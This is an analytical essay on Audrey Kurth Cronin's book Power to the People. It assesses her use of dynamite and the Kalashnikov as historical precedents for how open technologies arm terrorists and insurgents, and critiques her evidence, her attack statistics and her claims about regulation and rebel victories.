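# Dynamite, anarchists and the Kalashnikov: Audrey Kurth Cronin's historical analogies in Power to the People

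## The theory: which technologies reach terrorists and insurgents

Audrey Kurth Cronin is a historian and political scientist who studies terrorism. She advised the US Congress on the subject after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and her best-known book, *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), is about how terrorist campaigns decline. In *Power to the People: How Open Technological Innovation Is Arming Tomorrow's Terrorists*, which Oxford University Press published in November 2019 with a 2020 date, she argues that cheap, widely available technologies can give ordinary people and small groups the means to kill or coerce on a scale once reserved to states. She calls this lethal empowerment. She uses the history of dynamite and the Kalashnikov (the AK-47 assault rifle and its many derivatives and copies) to judge what drones, 3D-printed guns and artificial intelligence may do.

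Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) reviewed the book in *Roundtable XII-14* for H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians. In her reply there, Cronin restated her main question: "How and why do non-state actors innovate differently from state actors?" A non-state actor is a person or group that uses force without being part of a government, such as a terrorist, an insurgent or a militia. Most experts held that such actors are conservative and stick to proven guns and bombs, but good data on terrorist attacks begin only around 1970, and Cronin suspected that the last fifty years might be unusual. Historians date modern terrorism to the nineteenth century, when revolutionaries took up "propaganda of the deed", the idea that a violent act spreads a cause better than words. Scholars had also written far more about ideologies, leaders and organizations than about weapons.

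### Open and closed revolutions

Cronin's theory starts with who can get a technology while it is still new. In a closed technological revolution, governments or scientific elites restrict access. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. The United States built the first ones in secret, and governments have tracked their spread ever since. In an open technological revolution, the public can buy, use, alter and pass on the new technologies, and finds uses for them that the makers never planned. Dynamite is her leading historical example.

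In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, an article for the US Army War College's journal, Cronin (2020) contrasted closed and open periods of technological development. In a closed period, the armed forces set the requirements, contractors refine existing systems, and costs rise. In an open period, commerce drives development, and companies design products so that buyers can experiment with them without understanding how they work. She replaces "dual use", meaning parallel military and civilian applications, with "multiuse" for open periods, because hobbyists and consumers join the professionals. She also writes that open technologies diffuse, as the telegraph and the automobile did, rather than proliferate as nuclear weapons do.

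"Open" and "closed" describe access to a technology at a given date, and governments can change that access. The US government paid for much of the research behind the internet, satellite positioning and the smartphone, and from 1993 it deliberately opened maturing information technologies to commercial development. In the American University interview *Selling Terrorism Online*, Cronin called most of today's digital technologies "pretty old" but considered the number and variety of people around the world who can use them new. The Kalashnikov also began in a closed system, as a guarded Soviet weapon.

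### Why the nineteenth century

American strategists learned much of their trade from the nuclear age, and Cronin thinks those lessons mislead them. Histories such as Bernard and Fawn Brodie's *From Crossbow to H-Bomb* (1962) described how the major powers gathered ever more destructive weapons under their own control, culminating in Hiroshima. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, also matured in the nuclear age. It works much better against a few known opponents than against thousands of unknown buyers of a cheap device.

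Cronin finds a better precedent in the second half of the nineteenth century, when no clear line divided amateur from professional scientists. People bought wiring kits, chemicals and explosives at the hardware store or through the mail, and magazines such as *Scientific American* explained the new science to a newly literate public. Alfred Nobel experimented with nitroglycerin in a shed behind his family's home in Stockholm before he patented dynamite in 1867. Guglielmo Marconi invented his radio with homemade equipment in an attic in Bologna and patented it in 1896. Orville and Wilbur Wright, who manufactured bicycles, designed their airplane in a home workshop in Dayton, Ohio, and flew it in 1903. According to Cronin, high explosives, radio and the airplane cost their inventors less than $1,000 each. Armies came to depend on all three, though no government program had produced them.

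Cronin's parallel also includes communications. New undersea telegraph cables carried reports of "dynamitings" around the world, American newspapers filled their pages with the details, and anarchists printed their own papers and pamphlets. Cronin writes that by the time a gunman shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, accessible weapons, new media and small-group violence were present together, much as they are now.

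The inventions from the shed, the attic and the workshop support this argument less than their prominence suggests. They are good evidence that private inventors can transform war between states. But of the three, Cronin credits only dynamite in her article with changing the violence of non-state groups in that period, so the precedent for terrorism rests on one explosive and the press coverage it attracted. The Kalashnikov, her other case, fits even less well, because it dates from the middle of the twentieth century, when by her own account military innovation was mainly closed. An open period may help a weapon reach insurgents, but it isn't necessary.

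### The features of an attractive weapon

Access alone does not settle what a violent group will pick up, and Cronin ends the book with a list of the qualities that matter. The physicist Ruth Howes, who reviewed the book for APS, the American Physical Society, thought the list the most valuable part of the conclusion and quoted it. Howes's version lacks "cheap", which both Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, and Matthew Ormsbee, in Air University Press' review of *Power to the People*, include. Together the reviewers give eleven features. A nuclear weapon and a stick of dynamite make a simple test of them:

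| Feature | Nuclear weapon | Stick of dynamite, 1880s |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Governments guard it | Shops and mail-order sellers stocked explosives |
| Cheap | Takes a long state program | Sold in Oregon for 36 cents a pound |
| Simple to use | Takes specialists | Takes a blasting cap |
| Transportable | Usually travels by missile or aircraft | One person can carry it |
| Concealable | Hard to build or move unseen | Fits under a coat |
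| Effective | Destroys a city | Destroys a carriage or a room |
| Useful in many settings | War and deterrence | Mining, railroads, construction, assassination |
| Part of a cluster of technologies | Yes, but states control most of the cluster | Detonators, the telegraph, cheap newspapers |
| Symbolically resonant | Yes | Yes, as the anarchists' emblem |
| Open to unexpected uses | Hardly | A tool for blasting rock became a hand-thrown bomb |
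| No longer cutting-edge | The first dates from 1945, and access is still closed | Fourteen years past its patent when revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881 |

Nuclear weapons are by far the most destructive, but they fail nearly every criterion to do with getting, carrying and using them. This fits Cronin's argument. In a passage that Hammes quotes, she writes that weapons empower small groups by making it easier to mobilize people, act at a greater distance and coordinate, rather than by outclassing the advanced arms of states.

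Less extreme cases are harder to classify. As the reviewers report it, the list has no weights or threshold, and several features overlap, since something cheap and on open sale is already largely accessible. A kitchen knife has about the first seven features, yet nobody expects it to set off a worldwide surge of violence. So the cluster of supporting technologies, the symbolism and the unexpected use probably matter more for telling cases apart than the practical qualities at the top of the list. Avant pointed out that almost all of the features also favor peaceful uses.

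The last feature, that the technology is usually no longer cutting-edge, largely answers Cronin's question of how non-state actors innovate. States pay for invention and try to keep the results, while groups without laboratories buy or steal existing technology and put it to new uses. *Book Review − Power to the People* (Stiles, 2023) reports her example of the September 11 hijackers, who used airliners as manned torpedoes. Hammes, a retired Marine officer, gives two more cases. In 1986, Afghan fighters shot down three Soviet helicopters with four Stinger missiles, a purpose-built weapon from a closed government program. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali clansmen used handheld radios and cell phones to rally whole neighborhoods against an American raid. These were ordinary commercial goods, but the Somalis surprised the American command by combining them with runners on foot.

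### The debt to business theory

Cronin took much of this from the study of commerce. She uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology among many users through trade, copying and imitation, and her second chapter revisits the sociologist Everett Rogers's classic theory of it. As Avant points out, she draws more on Clayton Christensen, the Harvard business professor who wrote *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Christensen asked why successful companies lose to weaker newcomers. Established firms keep improving their products for their best customers, which he called sustaining innovation. In disruptive innovation, a newcomer offers something cheaper and simpler that looks inferior by the usual measures, sells it to people whom the big firms ignore, and improves it until the big firms are in trouble.

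In Cronin's version of the theory, the state is the established firm. In the chapter headings listed on Barnes & Noble's page for *Power to the People*, she puts the Predator and Reaper, large American military drones, under "Sustaining Technologies", calls the AK-47 "A Humble, Yet Disruptive Innovation", and warns that militaries face the innovator's dilemma. Dynamite also fits the theory well. Armies wanted explosives for long-range artillery and found dynamite too shattering and unstable, but revolutionaries judged it by a different standard because they wanted a small bomb.

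Christensen's idea helps to explain why insurgents adopt a humble weapon that officials overlook, but it gives little reason to expect that they will win with it. A disruptive company succeeds by taking its rival's customers, and a bombing campaign has no obvious equivalent.

### How Cronin built the evidence, and what two cases can prove

The book rests on ten years of data collection. Stiles reports that Cronin and a team of graduate assistants from George Mason University and American University compiled two databases, one on innovation in political violence and one on innovation by terrorists. Randall Law, the historian who introduced the roundtable, refers to "several" databases and praises her for posting them on her website for other scholars. She needed her own records because the standard ones start a century too late to cover dynamite. She wrote two long case studies around the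 data, one on dynamite and one on the Kalashnikov. Each has a chapter on how the weapon arose and another on how it spread.

Avant, a political scientist at the University of Denver, wondered why Cronin had chosen dynamite and the Kalashnikov and not other innovations, such as other small arms. Avant called this a quibble, but it deserves more weight, and Cronin answered it fully. She replied that the book does cover other firearms, from Samuel Colt's revolver to light machine guns, but none has had the Kalashnikov's effect on political violence. She put the Kalashnikov's distribution at five to ten times that of the next most common family of rifles, the American M-16, and noted that it appears on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah. She wanted to know why "two standout technologies" had such outsized effects when better ones did not, not to take a random sample of lethal technologies.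 She therefore also examined why rival explosives such as guncotton, ballistite and gelignite failed to catch on as dynamite did.

Social scientists call this way of choosing cases selecting on the dependent variable, and its limits are well known. Long case studies of two very successful weapons are good at showing how each traveled from its inventor to its users. They can't show how often technologies with the same features end up in terrorists' hands, because the sample leaves out the ones that never did. They also can't show which of the eleven features mattered most, because both weapons have nearly all of them. Both weapons were also destructive by design, and Ormsbee thought it "a significant leap" from them to social media and civilian drones.

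The explosives that failed to catch on partly solve this problem. A quality that dynamite had and guncotton lacked could help explain why dynamite spread. But they don't help explain why violent groups ignore some technologies that the public adopts eagerly. Akhli (2021) gives an example in *Power to the People*, a review from the Indonesia Defense University. Drones had been easy to buy in Indonesia for several years, and terrorists there already crowdfunded and radicalized themselves online. Yet they had not attacked with drones, and their methods had changed little since the Bali bombings two decades earlier.

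Evidence from one country up to 2021 does not refute Cronin, since adoption may have been slow. But her design lacks this sort of evidence, which matters because she wants to forecast. In a line quoted by Boyd Brown, another of the roundtable's reviewers, she presents lethal empowerment theory as a help in anticipating which new technologies will become popular tools of political violence. To forecast that, she needs to study technologies that did not become popular as well as those that did. Her reply that equally deep work on other explosives and firearms "would not tell us much" is fair for a history of two weapons, but it dismisses those cases too quickly for a theory meant to predict the next one.

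### Rapoport's four waves

Cronin places the weapons she studies within the political scientist David Rapoport's four waves of modern terrorism, periods in which similar violence spreads across many countries. Anarchists led the first wave in the late nineteenth century, anti-colonial movements the second, the radical left of the 1960s and 1970s the third, and religious extremists the fourth, from about 1980. Cronin links the waves to the technology of their day, from dynamite in the first to mobile digital devices in the fourth.

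Law regretted Cronin's use of Rapoport's four waves model, especially because her framework "doesn't really depend on" it. By Law's account, the model leaves out the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, in which the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government officials terrorized Black Americans in the decades after the Civil War. Law also argued that the model barely covers the origins of terrorism in the French Revolution, which encourages scholars to assume that only groups outside the state commit terrorism.

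Law is right about the list of features, since nothing in it refers to ideology or period. Cronin's account of origins is easier to challenge. She titles her first dynamite chapter "Dynamite and the Birth of Modern Terrorism", but the Klan formed within a year or so of the Civil War's end in 1865, before Nobel patented dynamite. If the Klan's campaign counts as modern terrorism, modern terrorism began without the new explosive, and dynamite's role was to arm one branch of it and spread that branch abroad.

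## Dynamite: records of attacks and a comparison of government responses

Dynamite reached revolutionaries through ordinary trade. Liquid nitroglycerin often killed the people who moved it, but Nobel's dynamite was stable enough to ship and store. Mines and building contractors bought it in bulk, as did railways boring long tunnels for their growing networks. Nobel tried to control the business by patenting dynamite and building factories around the world, but imitators soon copied it. Boyd Brown, writing in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, quotes Cronin's count of as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict a product that mines and railways depended on, even after a run of accidents and attacks.

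Most users could buy dynamite. Others stole it from work sites. Ravachol, the most notorious French bomber of the 1890s, and his associates stole theirs from a quarry outside Paris in 1892.

Cronin's 2020 article helps to explain why ballistite, a later Nobel invention, did not catch on with terrorists. It was more controlled than dynamite and therefore better suited to armies, and Cronin credits it with making rapid-fire artillery possible. Her reply in the roundtable does not explain why guncotton and gelignite also failed to catch on. Guncotton dates from the 1840s, and early factory disasters held it back. Gelignite's early failure is harder to explain, because Nobel developed it for blasting in the 1870s and it shared most of dynamite's practical advantages. The Irish Republican Army used a great deal of it in the twentieth century. Perhaps its main handicap in the 1880s was that dynamite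 had come first and was already famous.

### The users

Russia's People's Will (Narodnaya Volya) wanted to force constitutional change by killing the tsar. It tried and failed to kill Alexander II in December 1879, then killed him in March 1881 with bombs thrown in St. Petersburg. Dynamite was easy to get and carry, but making a reliable bomb still took skill. According to Crossland (2021), in *Radical Warfare's First "Superweapon"*, three men worked for fifteen hours to make four of the bombs for the 1881 attack. Their chief bomb maker, Nikolai Kibalchich, had already tried several other designs.

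The Irish bombers had a different purpose. Whelehan's *The Dynamiters* traces their campaign to a faction of the Fenians (Irish republicans) that planned it from the United States. The faction thought insurrection hurt the Irish more than it hurt the British authorities, so it set out to disrupt economic life in Britain and attacked symbolic buildings. On a Saturday in January 1885, three bombs exploded almost together in the House of Commons, Westminster Hall and the Tower of London. The Commons chamber was empty and the bombs injured few people, but they caused an international sensation. Many of the campaign's other bombs failed to explode, and the campaign met far more opposition than enthusiasm among Irish nationalists.

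A few months after the tsar's death, an international congress of revolutionaries in London endorsed propaganda of the deed. *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* (2019), a chapter in a handbook of anarchism, stresses that its practitioners were always a minority in the movement, and that most anarchists had turned against it by the mid-1890s. France suffered the worst of the attacks in that decade. *No one is safe*, a chapter in a Manchester University Press book, describes unemployed young men who read radical magazines and acted alone, while the police looked for a global conspiracy. Ravachol's bombs in Paris inspired others to attack the Chamber of Deputies and the city's cafés.

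In the United States, dynamite became part of the conflict between workers and employers. The historian Tim Messer-Kruse, interviewed in BackStory's *Segment from Blasts from the Past*, says dynamite seemed to be "the great equalizer" between the people and formal military forces. In May 1886, someone threw a dynamite bomb at police who were breaking up a workers' meeting near Haymarket Square in Chicago. Nobody has identified the bomber, but a court convicted eight anarchists, and the state hanged four.

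Even the basic facts of the most famous American case, the September 1920 bombing outside the Morgan bank on Wall Street, are uncertain. Hammes gives 30 dead and more than 300 wounded, *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* gives 38 dead, and Stiles gives 40. The lowest figure probably leaves out people who died later of their wounds. Historians usually describe the charge as dynamite. Investigators never solved the case, but Stiles attributes it outright to the Italian anarchist Mario Buda, whom the handbook chapter calls only the most likely suspect. Stiles also ranks it as the deadliest act of terrorism in the United States before the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. That ranking holds only if one leaves out white supremacist massacres, such as the killing of at least sixty Black men at Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873.

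### The attack records

Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings. Hammes writes that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, while Stiles gives a distance of 200 miles for most of the attacks in Europe. Both reviewers take this as a sign that attacks tended to happen where explosives were available.

The distances are too large to show that. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,700 square miles, more than England and Wales combined, and one with a radius of 200 miles is larger than Italy. A few dozen factories spread across Europe would have put most of its large cities inside such a circle, wherever the bombers got their dynamite. Manufacturers also wanted to be near mines, railways and ports, and those were the places with strikes, crowded working-class districts and radical newspapers. Trains also carried dynamite far from the factories.

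The same data could support a better test. Researchers could compare the share of bombings within 150 miles of a factory with the share of the population living there. They could also map the period's political shootings and stabbings. If those cluster around the factories just as closely, the distances only show where radicals lived. Timing would be the most persuasive evidence. If bombings rose in a district soon after a factory opened, but not in similar districts without one, supply would be a likely cause. Neither review reports such a comparison.

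Hammes gives a total of 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists in the United States from 1867 to 1934, or about three a year. Yet Hammes also cites a 1908 *New York Times* report of one bombing a month in Chicago alone. At that rate, Chicago would have reached 216 in eighteen years. Gamblers and extortionists were also setting off bombs in the city at the time, so Cronin's team may have been right to exclude most of these bombings, but the total then depends heavily on how they separated political violence from ordinary crime. Contemporaries were bad at making such distinctions. They called Indian nationalists anarchists and saw anarchism in Spanish labor disputes in which small explosions were almost routine.

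The attacks killed fewer people than the alarm suggested. Richard Bach Jensen, a leading historian of anarchist terrorism cited in *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed*, counted more than 200 dead and more than 750 injured in real or alleged anarchist attacks outside Russia between 1878 and 1914. Cronin writes of thousands of civilians killed or injured. The two figures may be compatible, since her period is longer and Russian revolutionaries attacked officials on a much larger scale after 1905.

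Jensen's total also includes the victims of guns and knives, which killed nearly all of the era's most prominent targets. Assassins stabbed the French president Sadi Carnot in 1894 and Empress Elisabeth of Austria in 1898. They shot the Spanish prime minister Antonio Cánovas in 1897, King Umberto of Italy in 1900 and President William McKinley in 1901. Cronin's article lists dozens of assassinations among the results of the wave that dynamite set off, but these five killers used older kinds of weapon. Hammes suggests a feedback loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism and the recruits carried out more attacks. That could explain how a bombing in St. Petersburg led to Carnot's stabbing in Lyon, but it would also mean that the publicity mattered more than the explosive.

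### The Orsini bomb

Bombings attracted that sort of publicity before dynamite was invented. In January 1858, the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini and two accomplices threw three homemade bombs at the carriage of Napoleon III outside the Paris Opera. By Crossland's count they killed 8 people and wounded 156, but the emperor survived. Orsini had hoped to set off a revolution in Paris and a war that would free Italy. The idea of the bomb as an equalizer was older still. In 1853, the German radical Karl Heinzen had called for a missile that one person could throw into a crowd of hundreds.

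Orsini's bomb spread without Nobel's inventions. Garibaldi's followers made their own versions, Polish rebels threw one at a Russian general in Warsaw in 1863, and someone threw two at the ruler of Egypt in 1866. The design also stayed in use after dynamite arrived. Kibalchich's bombs of 1881 had a dynamite charge but followed Orsini's basic principle. In 1893, an anarchist killed about thirty people in a Barcelona opera house with close copies of the original.

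Orsini's attack is a serious difficulty for the claim that modern terrorism was born with dynamite. He attacked a symbolic target in public, showed little concern for bystanders and expected the shock to bring political change. Crossland cites several historians who place the attack at or near the start of modern terrorism for such reasons. Dynamite did make this existing form of attack more powerful and far better known, so Cronin can still argue that it changed the scale. Crossland agrees that dynamite was more destructive than Orsini's bomb and eclipsed it in the 1880s. In a sample of forty-six threatening letters that the Paris police received around the time of Ravachol's trial, the writers mention dynamite at least twelve times and never mention Orsini's bomb.

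Dynamite's fame also distorted the record. Foreign newspapers called the Barcelona attack of 1893 a "dynamite outrage", whereas in 1881 the French press had attributed the tsar's death to Orsini bombs. A database that goes back to 1867 has to rely heavily on press reports, so it probably contains some of the same mistakes.

### Newspapers and 1914

Many bombers planned for the audience they could reach through the telegraph and the cheap press. In the 1890s they used their trials to publicize their aims. Anarchist papers translated the statements of Ravachol and of Émile Henry, who bombed a Paris café in 1894. Dealers in London sold exiles fake relics of dead bombers. The anarchist historian Max Nettlau described the attempts on heads of state in the late 1870s as "attacks by contagion". This evidence supports Cronin's view that the new media helped the violence spread.

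But newspapers also reported violence that never happened. In 1861, American papers reported that Abraham Lincoln's enemies were making ten thousand grenades like Orsini's, although the alleged plot was to shoot Lincoln. According to *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed*, publishers wanted to sell papers and often also wanted to discredit the labor movement. A surge in reported bombings is therefore weaker evidence of a real surge than it seems.

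Accessible weapons, new media and small-group violence, which Cronin sees combined in June 1914, explain little about why a world war followed. Gavrilo Princip shot Franz Ferdinand with a pistol, and officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped arm the conspirators, so the plot is a poor example of private citizens arming themselves with commercially available weapons. The earlier murders of Carnot, Elisabeth, Umberto and McKinley had not led to war. In July 1914, the great powers turned an assassination into a war through their alliances and mobilizations.

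Cronin does not deny this, and her article takes great-power politics into account. Her better argument about 1914 is that commercial advances in steel, machine tools, petroleum and high explosives went into weapons whose effects the European armies did not understand until they used them on one another. That is a strong case for watching civilian technology, but it concerns states.

### Controls on explosives

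Britain regulated the explosive itself. An 1875 law, passed after a series of industrial accidents, required licenses to make, store and sell explosives and provided for government inspections. In 1883, at the height of the Irish campaign, Parliament took a single day to pass a second law, which made it a serious crime to possess explosives for an unlawful purpose. Scotland Yard set up its Special Irish Branch the same year. The bombers struck the branch's offices in 1884 and, as Whelehan notes, destroyed some of its Fenian records.

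Licensing had been in force for years when the Irish bombing campaign began. It may have made the bombers' work harder and contributed to their many failures, but it did not apply in the United States, where they had their base. The campaign faded after 1885, the year William Gladstone, the Liberal leader, came to support Home Rule and gave peaceful nationalists hope. It is difficult to say how much the inspectors had to do with the decline.

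American controls began in the early twentieth century, when the railroads created their own bureau to inspect shipments of explosives. Congress backed it with federal transport rules in 1908. Such rules help prevent explosions in transit but do not address what buyers intend to do with the dynamite. The Explosives Act of October 1917, a wartime law, extended controls to the buyer's purpose. Blackwell's page for *Regulation of Explosives in the United States* quotes a contemporary guide to the act, which told makers and dealers to sell "only to those who have lawful need". The controls lapsed after the war, and permanent federal licensing began only in 1970.

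According to Hammes, regulation reduced the bombings in Europe, while in the unregulated United States they continued until the country dealt with the social causes. The dates fit this account poorly. Many European countries passed laws against explosives and radical groups after 1878, yet the worst French bombings came between 1892 and 1894, and bombers struck Barcelona in 1893 and again in 1896. If the 216 American bombings are part of Cronin's 1,291, about five in six took place outside the United States. Showing that regulation worked would require yearly counts of bombings in each country before and after its laws changed.

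### Police cooperation

According to Stiles, Cronin considers international cooperation between police and intelligence services essential to defeating this wave, especially in Europe. The best-known attempt was a conference that Italy called in Rome in late 1898, after an anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth. Twenty of the twenty-one countries there each agreed to set up a central office to collect and exchange information about anarchists, but Britain refused to sign. *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* concludes that the agreement mostly formalized what police forces were already doing and changed little in practice. Anarchists killed both Umberto and McKinley within three years of it. A second agreement followed in St. Petersburg in 1904, without Britain or the United States. Rapoport judged these efforts a failure because states' interests diverged.

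Government responses to the attacks changed policing. Forces adopted common methods of identifying suspects, became more professional and relied less on paid informers, some of whom had provoked the plots they reported. The American response left a similar legacy. After anarchists bombed the home of Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer in June 1919, federal agents rounded up thousands of immigrants in the Palmer Raids, which Cronin condemns as repression. The Wall Street bomb exploded within a year of the raids. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Epic Struggle Between Anarchists and the Surveillance State*, Steven Johnson argues that the threat from small anarchist groups led to modern surveillance systems. This is evidence of how the bombers changed the state, but weaker evidence of whether surveillance stopped them.

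### Repression and reform

Harsh punishment sometimes provoked more attacks. On February 5, 1894, France guillotined Auguste Vaillant, who had bombed the Chamber of Deputies without killing anyone. Henry bombed the café a week later. The state executed Henry in May, and in June an Italian anarchist stabbed President Carnot, who had refused to spare Vaillant. The killings then largely stopped. Bookforum's review of *The Dynamite Club*, John Merriman's history of Henry's attack, attributes this to the government's shift from executions to an amnesty for most radicals. But France had also passed severe laws against anarchist propaganda in 1893 and 1894, so leniency was not the only change.

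Jensen gives the most weight to social conditions. He argues that anarchist terrorism diminished dramatically once economic improvement and political reform had eased workers' grievances and the labor movement had absorbed many of the anarchists. Legal trade unions and parliamentary socialism gave workers a way to make gains without bombs, and historians have used the same argument to explain why anarchism never became firmly established in Britain. The explanation also fits what Hammes says about the United States. Its weakness is that reform came slowly and overlapped with other possible causes, including better policing and the First World War, which Rapoport thinks dampened the enthusiasm for assassination. In Spain, anarchists killed another prime minister in 1912 and tried to kill the king as late as 1913.

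Still, reform explains why the movements that had made dynamite famous disappeared, which Cronin's theory of access does not. Americans could buy dynamite with few federal restrictions for decades after 1934, the last year of her count, and it remained as cheap, portable and destructive as ever.

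## The Kalashnikov: production history, conflict statistics and attempts at control

Dynamite was on sale from the start. The Kalashnikov began as a Soviet military secret, and for years governments decided who received it.

The Kalashnikov grew out of a German idea, as the journalist C. J. Chivers recounts in a HistoryNet article adapted from his book *The Gun* (2010). During the Second World War, the German army developed an automatic rifle that fired a medium-power cartridge, light enough for one soldier to carry a few hundred rounds. Soviet troops captured some of these rifles, and in late 1945 the Soviet military opened a secret contest to design its own. The winner, Mikhail Kalashnikov, was a sergeant with limited education who worked with a team of officers and engineers. Soviet propaganda credited him with a flash of genius. Aleksandr Zaitsev, an engineer on the team, later said that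 the decisive redesign was his own idea and that Kalashnikov had opposed it.

Accounts of Cronin's book date the Soviet army's adoption of the rifle to either 1948 (Brown, in the roundtable by Law and colleagues) or 1949 (Stiles), probably because one date refers to the first trials with troops and the other to formal adoption. Stalin thought the rifle gave the Soviet army an edge and withheld it even from North Korea during the Korean War. According to Stiles, Soviet troops first used it in combat in 1953, when they put down an uprising in Berlin. In 1956 some rebels in Hungary also had Kalashnikovs, almost certainly captured from Soviet soldiers. Newspapers around the world printed a photograph of one of these rebels holding the rifle, so the public first saw it in the hands of an insurgent.

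### Aid, licenses and leaks

When Stalin died in March 1953, a single plant in the Urals was making the Kalashnikov. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used the rifle to win allies. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance formed in 1955, standardized its members' weapons, and factories opened in Bulgaria, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania. China began producing its own version in 1956. The Soviets shared the technology with North Korea by 1958 and later helped Egypt equip a plant. Yugoslavia took a rifle apart and copied it without a license. Brown quotes Cronin as saying that Kalashnikovs "became a form of global Soviet currency" when the ruble was worthless abroad.

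As Chivers explains, these factories followed state plans rather than demand, so they made far more rifles than their armies needed. The surplus went to friendly governments and rebel movements, and then passed out of their control. Hammes distinguishes between white markets (legal sales), grey markets (covert or legally doubtful transfers) and black markets (smuggling). In Uganda, the dictator Idi Amin's stockpile passed to warlords and to Joseph Kony's army of child soldiers. In Albania in 1997, crowds looted roughly half a million weapons of all kinds from government depots. The United States also supplied Kalashnikovs to the Afghans fighting the Soviets in the 1980s, and after 2001 it bought tens of thousands for its allies in Afghanistan and Iraq, many of which ended up with its enemies.

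### A closed weapon as a precedent

Cronin herself classes the rifle's development as a closed revolution, according to Stiles, so it fits her theory less well than dynamite does. Her best defense is that the rifle later spread much like an open technology, since dozens of factories copied it and no single government could withdraw it. Brown also reads the two case studies as a deliberate contrast between open and closed innovation.

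That defense does not explain why some closed weapons spread and others do not. Soviet nuclear weapons and the Kalashnikov both came out of Stalin's secret programs, but only the Kalashnikov spread beyond state control, partly because a rifle is far easier to make, but also because Soviet leaders chose to give rifles away.

Dynamite and the Kalashnikov also require different controls. A government can license people who buy dynamite, but the most important suppliers of Kalashnikovs were governments, so slowing the rifle's spread meant changing their foreign policy. This makes the rifle a good precedent for weapons that states supply to their proxies, and a weaker one for consumer goods. Rebels also used the Kalashnikov as its designers intended, whereas the anarchists turned a mining explosive into a weapon.

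### Why insurgents wanted it

Early machine guns widened the gap between states and their opponents. They were expensive and heavy, they needed crews, and manufacturers sold them almost only to governments. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with Maxim guns lost 48 men and killed more than 10,000 Sudanese, by estimates of the time. Roughly half the Sudanese fighters had no firearms.

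The Kalashnikov let one barely trained person fire an automatic weapon. Its heavy moving parts have enough energy to push through dirt, so it rarely jams. According to Small Arms Survey (2007), a yearbook from a research institute in Geneva, the rifle's designers wanted Soviet soldiers to be able to operate and repair it while wearing gloves. A version with a folding stock fits under a coat. Larry Kahaner, who wrote a popular history of the rifle, claimed that in many countries it cost less than a live chicken, although black-market prices were more often hundreds of dollars.

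Hammes argues that the rifle gave small units at least parity with government troops in close fights, and more than parity against many police and security forces. Because insurgents usually choose when to attack, parity when the fighting starts is a large advantage. This advantage lasts only while the fight stays close, since a rifle is little use against artillery or aircraft.

Chivers attributes the rifle's spread to Soviet policy rather than to these merits. Cronin's comparison with the American M-16 helps weigh the two explanations. Her range of five to ten Kalashnikovs for each M-16 roughly matches the uncertainty in the number of Kalashnikovs. The Small Arms Survey estimated 50 to 100 million in 2007, while Chivers, in History News Network's *From Russia With Blood*, said up to 100 million and called that ten times more than any other rifle. The early M-16 also jammed badly in Vietnam,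 which hurt its reputation, though the US military later fixed the worst faults.

The ratio measures how many rifles governments made, not which ones rebels preferred. The Irish Republican Army, for example, favored the American ArmaLite, a relative of the M-16, in the 1970s because sympathizers in the United States could buy it. The group acquired large numbers of Kalashnikovs only when Libya shipped them in the 1980s. Government policy probably explains why there are so many Kalashnikovs, though their design probably explains why old ones still work after decades of neglect.

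The rifle also became a symbol. Besides the two flags Cronin mentions, it appears on the coats of arms of Zimbabwe and East Timor, and it was on Burkina Faso's from 1984 to 1997. "Kalash" became a common boys' name in some African countries. Many people associated the rifle with the end of colonial rule, so part of its symbolism came from victories and can't be used to explain them. East Timor's guerrillas fought largely with rifles left behind by the Portuguese army or captured from Indonesian troops, yet their country chose a Kalashnikov for its emblem.

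### Did rebels win more often?

Brown quotes Cronin's main statistic on the rifle's effects, that rebels won 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent after 1950. She credits the Correlates of War Project, an academic database of wars, and warns that the Kalashnikov is not the only reason for the rise.

The first figure matches, to the decimal, a series by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, who drew most of his cases from that database. He published one version in an article, Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, and another in his 2005 book of the same title. The book gives the number of wars in each period and the percentage that the weaker side won, from which the number of wins follows:

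| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

Cronin's 55 percent is higher than the book's last figure and probably comes from the 2001 article, which ended in 1998 and covered a somewhat different set of wars. The word "rebels" is a larger problem, because Arreguín-Toft compared strong and weak "actors", which he defined as states or coalitions of states, though he thought the same logic applied to governments fighting rebels. For example, he counted the American war in Vietnam as a contest between the United States and North Vietnam. In the article he also coded stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so some of the weak side's "wins" were draws. He raised a related doubt in *Obstacles to enduring peace in asymmetric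 conflicts* (2007), where he allowed that the understanding of victory may have changed over time.

The weaker side's share of wins also began rising long before the rifle appeared. It had nearly tripled by 1949, four years before the Kalashnikov's first recorded use in combat. It then rose by another 16.3 percentage points, only slightly more than the 14.4 points of the previous half-century. The 16.3-point increase amounts to seven wars, and by a standard test for comparing two proportions, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in eight.

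Some of the best-known victories after 1950 came too early for the rifle to matter much. The Viet Minh defeated France in 1954, before the Soviets had begun to share it. The Algerians who won independence from France in 1962 fought mainly with older weapons. Arreguín-Toft discusses the spread of arms as a possible cause of the trend, but he starts with the semi-automatic rifles, mortars and machine guns that the Allied and Axis powers left in Asia and Africa during the Second World War. His account supports Cronin's general view that available weapons help the weak, but it suggests that the Kalashnikov deserves less of the credit.

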